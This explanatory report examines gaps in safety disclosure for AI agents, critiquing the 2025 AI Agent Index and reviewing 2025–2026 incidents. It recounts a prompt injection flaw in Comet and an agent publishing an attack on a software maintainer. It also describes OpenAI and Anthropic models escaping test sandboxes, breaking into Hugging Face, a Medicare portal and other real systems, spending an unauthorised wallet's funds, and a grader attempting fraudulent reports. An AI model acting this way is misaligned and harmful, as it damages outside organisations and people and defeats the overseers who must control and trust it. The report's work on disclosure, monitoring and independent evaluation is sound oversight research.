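|---|---|---|
| Empty fields, out of 1,350 | 198 (15%) | 227 (17%) |
| Empty safety fields, out of 240 | 133 (55%) | 135 (56%) |
| Empty fields outside the safety category, out of 1,110 | 65 (6%) | 92 (8%) |
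| Empty safety fields, enterprise agents | 67 of 104 (64%) | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Empty safety fields, browser agents | 25 of 40 (63%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Empty safety fields, chat agents | 41 of 96 (43%) | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Agents with known incidents | 5 | 8 |
| Agents without results from internal safety tests | 25 | 25 |
| Agents without information on third-party testing | 23 | 23 |

Of the 29 additional empty fields, 27 are outside the safety category. Some of this increase may come from partly filled fields, which could be counted as either empty or filled. In Comet's field on technical identification, for example, the annotator wrote "None found" but added that the browser's requests appear to come from the user's home internet address. The safety fields for Comet and watsonx Orchestrate contain no such mixed answers, which may help explain why the safety total hardly changed.

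The ranking by kind of agent only appeared to change between versions, because the first version had a labelling mistake. A caption there listed 67 of 104 fields as empty for browser agents and 25 of 40 for enterprise agents. Five browser agents have only 40 safety fields in total, so the labels must have been swapped. Press reports that ranked browser agents as the worst repeated the mistake. With the labels corrected, as in the table, enterprise agents had the largest share of empty fields in both versions.

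The cutoff remained 31 December 2025, so the number of agents with known incidents rose because the researchers changed the entries. They expanded the safety incidents field to include reported vulnerabilities. This suits Comet better, because Brave found a flaw in it, not an attack on real users. Claude Code, Manus and ServiceNow's AI Agents were added to the count. The wider definition doesn't explain the addition of Claude Code, because the espionage campaign that used it would also have counted as an incident under the old definition.

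These additions weaken the claim that incidents concentrate in browser agents. The claim was more reasonable in the first version, where two of the five browser agents had known incidents, compared with one of the 12 chat agents and two of the 13 enterprise agents.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Some conclusions in the paper's summaries go beyond what missing documentation can show. In the conference version, Staufer and colleagues list as a key finding that "most agents do not disclose their AI nature" by default. This is based on 21 agents whose default behaviour is undocumented. The team did not test how agents introduce themselves, so some of the 21 may disclose that they are AI even though no help page mentions it.

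The same problem affects the finding that four agents have no documented way to stop them. The finding accurately describes the documents, but a newspaper could easily report that nobody can stop these agents.

Other inconsistencies are minor. Staufer and colleagues name PacketLabs as the company that tested HubSpot's software, then fault HubSpot in the same sentence for giving no details of the "testing entity". They rate browser agents as a group at L4 to L5, but rate ChatGPT Atlas, one of the five, at L2 to L4.

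The paper's count of agents with their own system card also varies, between two and four. The difference matters most for Claude Code, which relies on the card for Opus 4.5. Anthropic describes that card as an evaluation of a large language model, with agent safety as one of several topics, alongside honesty and the model's welfare. In the conference version, Staufer and colleagues refer to four agents with "agent-specific safety evaluations", which is more accurate. The widely reported figure of four agents with their own system card is therefore, if anything, too high.

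### How much error could the results absorb?

The researchers disagreed on only 37 of the 1,350 fields, but that doesn't mean the entries are right. According to Staufer and colleagues, a second annotator reviewed existing entries. Someone who reads a plausible answer is less likely to disagree with it than someone who researches the field independently. Many fields, such as the developer's name, also leave little room for disagreement.

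Each annotator filled in the same fields for every agent, which made the entries more consistent. But it also meant that if one annotator misunderstood what counts as third-party testing, the mistake could recur in all 30 entries. A reviewer with the same misunderstanding would not catch it.

The check with GPT-5.2 has similar weaknesses. The model's input included the existing annotation, which may have steered it towards the same answer. The model was also told to leave out general company information unless specifically relevant to the field. That makes sense for a survey of products, but large companies often put security information on a page that covers everything they sell. An annotator checked every suggestion the model made, but this check could not recover pages that both had missed.

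The finding that most safety fields are empty (56%) would no longer hold if the researchers had missed information for 15 fields, or one for every two agents. The IBM and Perplexity cases make errors on that scale conceivable. The finding that most agents have no published internal test results is much more secure. It would be overturned only if ten of the 25 agents listed as having no published results did have them, and test results are harder to overlook than a sentence on a help page. For third-party testing, the corresponding number is eight of 23.

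The finding that more than half of the safety fields are empty also depends on which fields count as safety fields. The Index records compliance with standards and safety frameworks under company and accountability. If both counted as safety fields, 150 of 300 would be empty, which is exactly half. Keeping them separate is reasonable, because neither a SOC 2 audit nor a general framework shows how an agent behaves. Still, "more than half" is less reliable than the counts for particular items, such as the five agents with published results from internal safety tests.

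### Few companies checked their entries

According to the AI Agent Index, 23% responded to the request for corrections by the time of publication. This figure could refer to seven of the 30 agents or five of the 22 companies. The researchers received substantive comments on only four agents, and they incorporated those comments. Companies had four weeks to submit corrections, a period that included the Christmas holidays in many countries.

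The response rate was lower than for the 2024 edition. Staufer and colleagues say this is because that edition included many academic research groups, which were more willing to reply.

The researchers promised companies confidentiality, which may have encouraged them to reply. But it also means readers cannot tell which four entries the developers helped to correct, or whether IBM and Perplexity raised their objections before publication or only afterwards. If an entry omits a document, a company that didn't reply has less cause to complain, but the entry would still mislead buyers.

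Uneven participation can also affect comparisons between agents. A large developer with staff who deal with researchers may point out every relevant page, while a smaller one ignores the email. The large developer's agent could then appear better documented even if both had published equally useful information. There were only four substantive replies, so this cannot explain the overall lack of safety information, but it could affect the order of two agents whose counts differ by one or two fields.

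### What the researchers acknowledge

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may contain mistakes and may have missed agents that qualified. They also list limits that follow from its design:

- Their criteria favour the most significant agents, so the results may not apply to less prominent products.
- Search volume favours consumer products over software that businesses use internally.
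- They read documents in English and Chinese only. Two of the agents come from German companies and one from a Norwegian company.
- They relied on public information, so they may have missed tests and risk management that companies keep internal.

The first limit could make the general picture look better than it is. A company worth over a billion dollars can usually afford to write and publish more than a start-up can. If its products lack safety reports, those of small developers probably do too. This is an inference, because the researchers did not sample smaller companies. Specialised agents could be different, since a company that sells a medical agent, for example, may have to follow rules that don't apply to a general assistant.

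Staufer and colleagues warn that people could quote their work selectively to misrepresent an agent or make inadequate safety measures look legitimate. To guard against this, they distinguish "None found" from "None", explain the context in each entry and publish everything. Anyone can download the annotations and open archived copies of the linked pages, and the paper includes the prompts the researchers gave the language models and their email to the companies. The people who produced Claude Code's long sample entry declare no conflicts of interest relating to Anthropic.

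The team does change entries, since it removed the Amazon dispute. But the disputed remarks about watsonx Orchestrate were still there five months after publication. Corrections may take a long time, or the researchers may not have accepted IBM's account.

### Do other surveys agree?

The 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index described agents as of 31 December 2024. In the conference paper, Staufer and colleagues write that both editions found clear shortcomings in transparency about safety. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated teams would be, because five of the nine authors had also worked on the 2024 edition.

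In the 2024 edition, 19.4% of the 67 systems had a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% had reported external safety evaluations. In the 2025 edition, half of the agents have a safety framework and 23% have some information on third-party testing. The higher figures may partly reflect a change in which agents were included, because the 2025 edition concentrates on popular products and large companies, while the 2024 edition included many academic projects. A university group that releases an experimental agent has little reason to write a company-wide safety framework. To measure a trend, the researchers would need to ask the same questions about the same products in both years.

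The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index provides better outside evidence. It comes from a largely separate team, although one of its authors, Kevin Klyman, gave Staufer's team feedback on drafts. It scores 13 companies on what they disclose about their main foundation models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though new questions and newly included companies may account for part of the fall. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use the models and the effects of that use. The gaps in disclosure that the AI Agent Index found are therefore part of a wider pattern.

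IBM had the highest score in that survey, at 95, yet watsonx Orchestrate has only two of its eight safety fields filled. IBM may be far more open about its own models than about a platform on which customers build agents, often with other companies' models. Or Staufer's team may have missed relevant documents. IBM's monitoring announcement is some evidence for the second explanation, but the information in it belongs under autonomy and control and would not fill any of the six empty safety fields.

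The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices. In the summer 2025 edition, none of the seven companies received an overall grade above C+, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. These three companies also produced all four of the agent-specific evaluations that Staufer's team found. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual report on the whole field, also found that standardised tests of responsible AI were rare among major developers.

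These surveys mostly assess companies and their models, so they support the general pattern but don't verify individual entries on agents. The most useful check would be for another team to fill in the safety fields for the same 30 agents without seeing the existing answers. Using the archived pages, the team could test how consistently the original researchers applied their rules, and a fresh search could find documents the researchers missed. There are 240 safety fields, so this would be much less work than repeating the whole Index.

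## What have incidents shown about disclosure?

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 only partly support one argument for publishing safety information about agents, which is that people otherwise discover weaknesses only when somebody exploits them. Researchers found the best-known flaw in Comet before any known attack. At OpenAI and Anthropic, agents broke into real systems and nobody noticed for weeks or months.

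A company can disclose safety information at two points, and may do it well at one and badly at the other. Before release, it can publish its test results, usually in a system card, so that people can decide whether and how to use the product. After an incident, it can report what happened, so that those affected can respond and other developers can look for the same problem.

### Flaws in Perplexity's Comet

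Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025. Brave, which was building a similar agent into its own browser, examined Comet for comparison and reported a flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed part of a web page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request, which let instructions planted on a Reddit page take over the assistant.

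Perplexity tried to fix the flaw within two days, but Brave found the fix incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then found that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack and reported it again. In October Brave described further flaws in AI browsers. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that Brave's post did not make clear whether the companies had fixed them.

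The first flaw became public through a demonstration 42 days after Comet's release. This was partly luck, because it depended on a competitor's interest in Comet. An attacker could have found the flaw earlier without anyone knowing. In the meantime, users had little information about Comet's safety, and the AI Agent Index still listed no safety test results for it at the end of the year.

A system card would probably have helped here, but only if it reported test results and didn't just describe Comet's defences. If Perplexity had published how often planted instructions took over the assistant, cautious users could have avoided using it while logged in to their email. To measure this, Perplexity would have had to try such attacks on Comet, and it would probably have found the flaw, since Brave found it without inside access.

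Brave has a commercial reason to publicise a rival's weaknesses, but Perplexity acknowledged this one. Publishing it also helped people who had never used Comet. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released ChatGPT Atlas. Brave's later findings convinced Sahib that the whole industry was at severe risk. If Sahib is right, Comet's record is weak evidence that it was less secure than browsers nobody had examined.

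### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to speed up matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, turned it down because the task was open only to human contributors, PC Gamer reported. The agent behind the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. The post accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media. Willison (2026) concluded from the account's profile that the agent ran on OpenClaw, which is open source.

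Shambaugh revealed the case himself on his blog within days. Free Malaysia Today reported that an anonymous person later claimed to own the agent and to have given it only general instructions to contribute to such projects. That claim is hard to check, and the owner may have had a larger part in the post than they admitted. 404 Media warned that people were exaggerating what agents do alone, and pointed out that humans had clearly produced much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for agents.

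The press coverage also contained an AI error. Shambaugh complained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the technology site Ars Technica had attributed sentences to him that he never wrote, and Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated them. Surveys such as the Index rely partly on outside reports for their lists of incidents, so they could repeat mistakes like this.

This case fits the argument for disclosure better than Comet does, because the agent's behaviour became known only when it harmed someone. But a system card would have done little to help Shambaugh, who had not chosen to use the agent and had no reason to read one. It might have helped the owner if it had warned that an unattended agent may publish claims about real people and recommended requiring approval for every post. Shambaugh needed a way to find the owner and have the agent stopped. Incident reporting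 would not have provided that either, since nobody had taken responsibility for the agent.

By August 2026 there was another OpenClaw case. A user asked an agent to book him into a gym class, and the agent broke into the gym's administrative system and interfered with the waiting list, according to the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. A published test of the agent on everyday bookings might have warned him.

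### OpenAI's 19 published cases

The largest group of incidents came from inside OpenAI. The first to attract wide attention was an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026. OpenAI published its own account on 21 July, explaining that models had broken out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

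OpenAI had a warning before this. On 4 July, its staff learned from an outage on an internal system that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company withdrew that access, fixed the system and continued training. The Center for AI Safety reported that OpenAI described these events publicly in a conference talk on 5 August. An immediate report might not have protected Hugging Face, but it would have given other AI companies a reason to check their own agents two or three weeks earlier.

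On 4 September, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

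OpenAI published those rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on model behaviour from the previous six months. The voluntary framework covers misalignment, meaning that a model acts in ways its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted.

By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, on 26 June, a model under test paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September. In another, which OpenAI rated critical, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts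 about whether the action was ethical, so the evidence was in OpenAI's logs long before anyone read it.

The delays may be getting shorter. An incident from 6 October, in which an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports, was on the page within ten days. But that is one case, and the page can include only incidents that OpenAI has found and decided to publish.

A system card probably would not have warned of these cases. In July OpenAI reported that it had taken an internal model offline because of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's evaluations had missed that behaviour, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the report. A card based on those evaluations would therefore have left it out. Better monitoring would have found the incidents sooner, and OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs.

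### The Medicare portal

An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of public models. The Australian government considered the delay in disclosing the break-in the main problem. The table compares the dates with those of Anthropic's incidents, all in 2026.

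| Incident | When it happened | Company found it | Company told those affected | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | By September | September |

OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to tell Australia. It found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later said it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

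Some of the delay occurred on the Australian side. OpenAI's notice was easy to miss because it went to an email address where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows, from documents the government later gave to parliament, that the news took nine days from OpenAI's email to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

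The government announced the breach on 24 September. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, had published a notice about the risks of AI agents, prompted by the Hugging Face incident. When it published the notice, the agency did not know that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

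OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. The delay still mattered because other intruders could have used the same vulnerability. Services Australia's staff could still confirm it in mid-September, which suggests that the portal had been open for about three months. An email on 12 August giving only the vulnerability's rough location would have let them start fixing it a month earlier.

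A system card would not have served the same purpose, because the agent was not a product and officials who run a statistics website have no reason to study documents about an American company's unreleased models. A written procedure was not enough either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published three weeks before the breach, has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. The Medicare breach may not have counted as critical under that framework, in which case the threshold was too high to protect Services Australia.

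### Anthropic's four intrusions

Anthropic began checking its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face intrusion. It examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day. All occurred in cybersecurity exercises, where a model has to break into a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave it access, and it attacked real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations the company had reached by then had not noticed anything.

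These intrusions might never have become known if Anthropic had not looked. The exploitation alone revealed nothing, contrary to the argument that weaknesses become known when somebody exploits them.

Anthropic published its report in July, six days after finding the incidents, and withdrew part of its explanation in a fuller assessment in September. It had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, and said the models seemed to have mistaken the real internet for a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating their surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and that they pursued their task recklessly. It also added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

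Anthropic's experience shows why a company might want to wait for a complete account, as OpenAI had, but the affected organisations could act without one. They needed to know only that the model had got in and what it had taken, so that they could change passwords and close the gap. Anthropic could tell them that within days, and later correct its explanation of why the model had attacked without harming them.

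Earlier system cards gave a partial warning of these incidents by describing milder forms of the same behaviour. One Claude model had justified fixing prices in a simulated business, and another had searched a computer for users' login details. A careful reader could have learned that Claude models sometimes overstep to finish a task, but not that they might break into a stranger's systems. Anthropic concedes that its own pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

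The gap was in Anthropic's choice of tests, which had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. When the company built one afterwards, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic has added such exercises to its pre-release tests. Incident reports can therefore improve later system cards, including those of other companies that read the reports and copy the test.

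Outside testers found another case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet during the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a mistaken setup cannot explain the incident.

### Why an empty incident record is weak evidence

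In January 2026, a Claude model broke into real systems during Anthropic's tests for the first time. The public still knew of no such case on 20 July, so the lack of reported incidents was not a good reason to feel reassured about the company.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for incidents of its own, and that search changed Anthropic's record. The Center for AI Safety reported that Meta then found similar cases among its own models. Anthropic staff found the company's fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which is fairly good evidence that the runs it scanned contained no other cases of that severity. Most companies have published no comparable search.

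The same caution applies to the Index. Half of the eight agents with known incidents come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, the companies that Staufer and colleagues rated as the most thorough in reporting on safety. Some of the other 22 agents may be safer, but others may have few users, attract little interest from security researchers or have customers who never read the logs. A business comparing two agents would learn more by asking each developer how it looks for incidents than by counting the ones it has reported.

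The length of a company's incident list depends on more than its honesty, though. OpenAI and Anthropic probably have more incidents to find, because they build some of the most capable models, run them in enormous numbers and sometimes remove their safeguards for testing. Even a company that publishes a lot may also leave something out, as OpenAI acknowledged the wiki posts only after outsiders revealed them.

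The 2026 intrusions also fall outside the Index's scope, because it excludes agents that companies use only internally. OpenAI could have filled in all eight safety fields for each of its five products without disclosing the agent that entered the Medicare portal. For the same reason, these incidents are poor evidence of how often a product such as Claude Code causes harm. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked its first three intrusions.

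The four incidents are still relevant to customers because Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, which caused two of them, are not purely internal models. A business that builds an agent on such a model takes on the same tendencies, and its protection depends partly on the safeguards in its own scaffold.

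## What should a safety report contain, and who can check it?

A business that builds an agent on another company's model needs evidence about the finished agent, and so do its customers. Staufer and colleagues ask developers to provide a system card for each agent, documentation of its sandboxing, and a policy on web conduct. They want developers to strengthen these safeguards as well as describe them. They also call on researchers to develop evaluations of agents using their tools, and suggest to policymakers that voluntary reporting is not enough.

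Some of these requests take much more work to meet than others. A developer already knows whether its agent runs on a virtual machine and whether it tries to get past CAPTCHAs, so it could publish both facts in an afternoon. The work involved can't be the reason 16 of the 30 agents have no clear public statement on web conduct. Testing the whole agent takes much more work.

### Templates for a report

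Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, which are short documents that accompany a trained model and describe its intended uses and measured performance. System cards later extended the idea to whole systems.

A card can give a failure rate of 2% and still leave out who ran the test, how long they had and who paid them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a template for reporting this context. Three of the paper's four authors later worked on the Index. Under the template, testers justify their choices, state their assumptions and limitations, and report on six features of the audit. The researchers also scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each feature 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

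| Feature | What the report should give | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | The testers' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | Whether the test covers the model or the scaffold, its purpose, and when the results expire | 1.25 |
| Method | The set-up and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | The testers' access to the system, computing power, time and funding | 0.35 |
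| Integrity | How the testers were chosen and paid | 0.15 |
| Review | Independent checks, contact details and a way to submit corrections | 1.10 |

The scores measure how fully a report covers each feature, so a thorough report on a weak test could score well. Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information on access and resources, and only three on integrity. Those three mostly described contracts with people who provided human scores for comparison, not with the auditors. Readers usually couldn't tell how long the testers had, and a short test is likely to find fewer failures.

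None of the 20 reports gave criteria for when its findings would become obsolete. Staufer, Yang and colleagues suggest using substantial retraining of the model, a changed component or a new context of use as criteria. The lack of criteria is especially serious for agents because a developer can change the model, tools or permissions at any time.

For documenting agents, Staufer and colleagues offer the Index's own entries, which they call agent cards. They wrote in 2026 that no comparable framework existed. The 45 fields are a good checklist, but the filled ones average only 14 words, which is enough to record that an agent has sandboxing but hardly enough to explain what the sandboxing prevents. A developer could use the Index's fields as a list of topics and the audit card to describe each test. The audit card's information can go into a system card rather than a separate document.

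### A report for an invented shopping agent

Suppose a start-up with 15 employees sells Trolley, an agent that buys office supplies for small companies. Trolley runs on a model from a large AI company. Each customer connects a payment card and its supplier accounts, sets spending limits and decides which orders need approval. The table shows what Trolley's safety report might contain. All the details are invented.

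| Item | Example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Trolley 3.2, the exact model version and the test dates | Builder |
| Model training and behaviour | Tests for deception, fraud and exceeding instructions | Model developer |
| Tools | Browser and card payments, but no email | Builder; the accounts connected depend on the customer |
| Sandboxing | A virtual machine that can't reach the customer's computers | Builder |
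| Web conduct | Signs requests, respects robots.txt, leaves CAPTCHAs to the user | Builder |
| Approval and stopping | Asks before orders over £50; a stop button cancels unpaid orders | Builder for the defaults; the rest depends on the customer |
| Ordinary orders | 600 test orders: 9 wrong quantities, no duplicate payments | Builder |
| Planted instructions | Share of attacks that succeed on the first attempt and within 100 attempts | Builder |
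| Largest loss without approval | £250 a day with the default limits | Depends on the customer |
| Incidents | Two mistaken orders, and how the company searched its logs | Builder; model developer for incidents elsewhere |
| Expiry | New tests after any change to the model, tools or default permissions | Builder, if the model developer announces its changes |
| Testers | Names, payment, time and access | Builder |

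The start-up can test how the model behaves inside Trolley, but it can't see how the developer trained the model or whether the model has broken into anyone's systems during internal tests. It could link to the model's system card for this information, and should mark anything the card doesn't cover as "not available from the model developer". A buyer would then know what is missing and whom to ask.

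Trolley made no duplicate payments in 600 test orders, which gives reasonable confidence only that its true rate of duplicates is below about 0.5%. If the rate were 0.5%, the chance of seeing no duplicates in 600 independent orders would be 0.995 to the power of 600, or about 5%. A customer that places 2,000 orders a year could therefore still pay twice for up to about ten of them.

For planted instructions, the report needs success rates for both single and repeated attempts, because readers can't calculate one from the other. The published rate for a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7%. If every attempt had that same chance, independent of the others, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The published figure for 100 attempts was 63%, probably because some attacks are much harder than others, even when the attacker keeps trying.

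The largest possible loss depends on settings that customers can change. By default, Trolley can place five orders a day of up to £50 each without approval, so a hijacked agent could waste £250 a day. If a customer raises the limits to 20 orders of £400, this rises to £8,000 a day with the same model and scaffold. The start-up can't test every combination of settings, but it could test the default and the loosest settings it allows, and show customers their maximum daily loss whenever they change a limit.

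### Cost, selective tests and other objections

A report like this would be hard work for a team of 15. Staufer, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time from auditors who are already short of resources, and the burden may be greatest for small organisations. Trolley's builder could fill in about half the table from what it already knows. The tests are the expensive part, but the builder can rerun them for later versions, and small companies could share copies of shop websites and sets of planted instructions. Cost remains a serious objection to requiring every small developer to hire outside testers, but it hardly excuses the many companies in the Index that are worth over $1 billion.

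The builder could also choose 600 easy orders. An audit card would require it to justify the choice, which might expose an obviously lenient test but wouldn't prevent one. Model developers face a similar problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. A better safeguard is for outsiders to choose some of the tests and not show them to the builder before running them. The objection still applies to any report that only the developer has checked.

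Safety results can still be useful after an update if the report's version and expiry items show which version they describe. This largely addresses the concern some developers may have that a report is pointless because the next update will make it out of date. Trolley's builder can also keep using a fixed version of the model where the developer offers one. But if the developer changes the model without announcing it, neither the builder nor its customers would know that the results had expired.

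Publishing weaknesses may also help attackers. Staufer and colleagues considered this objection to the Index and replied that they had used only public information about major commercial products and had not looked for new vulnerabilities. A company that publishes its own test results can't say the same, because those results are new. But it can publish only the rate at which attacks succeeded, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5, and keep the details private. A high rate might still draw attackers to Trolley, but its customers would bear the losses, and they need the figure to decide whether to lower their spending limits.

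### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Customers could check parts of Trolley's report by placing a few orders and trying the stop button. Outside researchers could test the finished product without the builder's help, as Brave did with Comet. But anyone checking the incidents or the model's training would need access to company records. The Index found no information on third-party testing for 23 of its 30 agents, and the most ambitious outside checks of late 2026 concern the large AI companies.

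Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators should work inside AI companies. It points out that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's controls and procedures as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work itself, but the incidents of 2026 support its argument.

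Anthropic announced the most extensive arrangement on 15 October 2026. It gave six METR staff equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

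Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, in Ukrainian). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

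METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it free access to their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a second commercial interest to declare. Both interests would appear in the integrity part of an audit card.

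### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" there too. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It involves Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine human control and whether anyone could detect it. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo explains that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm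 a statement, Apollo may say so.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. It set out its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read the models' written reasoning.
- They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
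- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and pays for computing power, but doesn't pay Transluce or its staff.
- Transluce controls what it writes, apart from redactions, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The last restriction matters because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, the public might not learn of it from Transluce's report.

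METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment, but welcomes the extra help.

Critics said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations,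 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

The new terms still give evaluators more freedom than the contracts OpenAI described a year earlier. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it reviewed and approved outside testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Now Transluce has editorial control, and Transluce and Apollo can both explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions.

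These arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are not designed to check agent products. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. METR's work at Anthropic covers the company's risks, incidents and practices, which may involve Claude Code, but a customer couldn't learn from it whether Trolley pays twice. OpenAI's earlier testing came closer to checking a product, since experts helped assess ChatGPT Agent by trying out biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers even harmful requests. But they were testing for dangerous knowledge, which doesn't show how the agent handles a customer's money or data.

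### Government testers and public trackers

The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, with results reported in August, and the biological safeguards in ChatGPT Agent, but neither set of tests was a general safety check of an agent product. The institute chose how much internet access to give Mythos 5, and a company selling an agent might allow less access or require more approvals.

The institute can publish at least some of its findings. Late in 2024, it and its American counterpart published evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both evaluations scored well above average in the survey by Staufer, Yang and colleagues, although neither contained any information on integrity. The Singapore and Korean institutes didn't name the models they tested, so a buyer can't use their results to choose between products.

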